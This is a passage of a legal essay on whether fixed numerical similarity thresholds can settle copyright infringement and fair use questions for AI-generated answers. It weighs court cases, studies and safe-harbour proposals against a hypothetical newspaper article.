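Hacohen and Elkin-Koren (2026), in *Majoritarian Signals*, suggest a more modest role, with a model's output serving as evidence for a court and not as the answer. One of their methods uses autocompletion to estimate how generic a text is. For the Courier, an expert could give a model the bare facts about the wells and ask for a thousand openings. If 400 began with a resident at her tap, that choice would look ordinary. If none mentioned a drain, the editors would have a better reason to list that image. The model must not have trained on the Courier's article, or it might repeat the image from memory. This seems the most useful job for a language model here, because it helps with the step that word counts can't do.

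### Should a number decide?

Even a reliable similarity score would leave open how much similarity is too much. The case for settling that with a fixed number has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The legal questions turn on measurable facts.
2. The available measures are valid for those facts.
3. Someone can fix a cut-off in advance.
4. A number can therefore replace the judgment, at least in ordinary cases.

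The premise that substantial similarity is a measurable fact is more defensible than it may seem. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (2023) says that no simple formula can replace the test for substantial similarity, but also calls it a "factual" question that juries usually decide. If the question is what ordinary people would think of two texts, a survey of 500 people should answer it at least as well as 12 jurors. The federal appeals court for the western states also divides the test in a way that suits measurement. According to *Beyond Pairwise Comparisons* (2026), experts first compare objective elements such as plot and dialogue, and the jury then considers the works' "total concept and feel".

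Data cannot settle the purpose of a use, because they cannot show how broadly a judge should describe it. They can settle only part of the question of market harm, since an experiment can measure how many readers stayed away from the sources, but a court still has to decide which of those readers matter.

B and D show that the measures aren't valid yet. They could become valid if they matched the results of enough decided cases, but very few exist. Clifford Chance's *AI and copyright* (July 2026) counted three trial-court rulings on fair use in AI training, each with very different reasoning. The *Ross* appeal has since added another opinion. All of them concern training, so they would be a poor guide to a cut-off for answers.

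A single similarity cut-off set in advance would be too strict for weather reports and too lax for poems. The less original a work is, the more similarity courts require, according to *Not All Similarities Are Created Equal* (2024). In *Apple v. Microsoft* (1994), Apple lost because the Windows interface was similar but not "virtually identical" to its own fairly unoriginal one. Separate cut-offs for each kind of work would help, but the Courier's article contains both nitrate figures and the drain. Liu and colleagues chose their cut-offs by trying many values and keeping whichever scored best, which a legislature can't do for cases that haven't happened.

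Congress rejected a formula when it wrote fair use into the statute in 1976. The House committee wrote in its report that "no generally applicable definition is possible", a passage the Department of Justice quotes to Judge Stein. Congress could still enact a numerical test, but until it does, a judge can't decide fair use by a number.

In *Campbell*, the Supreme Court told courts to weigh the four factors together, which is a better reason to doubt cut-offs. A good purpose can justify more copying, so the right limit for one factor depends on the others. Under a rule against copying more than 25 words in a row, D would fail because of its quotation and B would pass. A weighted score could take purpose into account, but someone would have to choose the weights, and Scharrenberg and Sun set theirs by rule of thumb.

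A known cut-off is also easy to game. If the limit were seven words in a row, a developer could have its system change a word before each copied run reached seven, and the output would look roughly like B. Passing a test for copied wording doesn't necessarily remove the other similarities, as Scharrenberg and Sun found when they trained models to forget certain passages. Exact copying of those passages fell to zero. Similarity in style and content also fell a lot, but stayed above its level in the original models.

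Gaming the test isn't always harmful, though. If the test also counted the elements on the editors' list, the easiest way to pass would be to write the safer rewrite of B, which takes facts without copying expression, the kind of reuse copyright law is meant to encourage.

Supporters of thresholds can reasonably reply that everyone already uses numbers. The news publishers ask for judgment only on articles that pass their 80 percent and 16-word rules, and OpenAI limits how many words an answer can take from one source. According to Jenner & Block, Judge Bibas compared 2,830 questions with the headnotes in *Ross* and found strong evidence that the drafters had copied 2,243 of them. Supporters argue that courts would do better with agreed numbers than with each side picking its own. IPWatchdog's *AI and Copyright* (2026) likewise argues that technical and economic analysis can supply evidence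 that fair use disputes have lacked.

The reply is right about measures but goes too far on cut-offs. The publishers use their rules to identify the clearest matches and leave the other articles to a jury, while Bibas's total is the sum of thousands of separate comparisons, so neither number is enough to decide a hard case. Courts could adopt standard methods of sampling and scoring, so that two experts who study the same chatbot get the same figures, without setting a number that means infringement.

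A one-sided cut-off might still work. Henderson and colleagues proposed safe harbours, meaning legal protection for developers who use strong technical tools to prevent infringement. A safe harbour for answers could protect any text that shares only very short runs of text with its source and reuses nothing on the editors' list. C would qualify, and B would go to a judge.

The list would have to be part of the rule, because a safe harbour based only on word counts would protect B, including the drain. In the Cohere case, Judge McMahon declined to decide by percentage, and Naraghi explains in *Courts Decline to Short Circuit AI Copyright Claims* that even partial copying may infringe if it takes the "heart" of a work.
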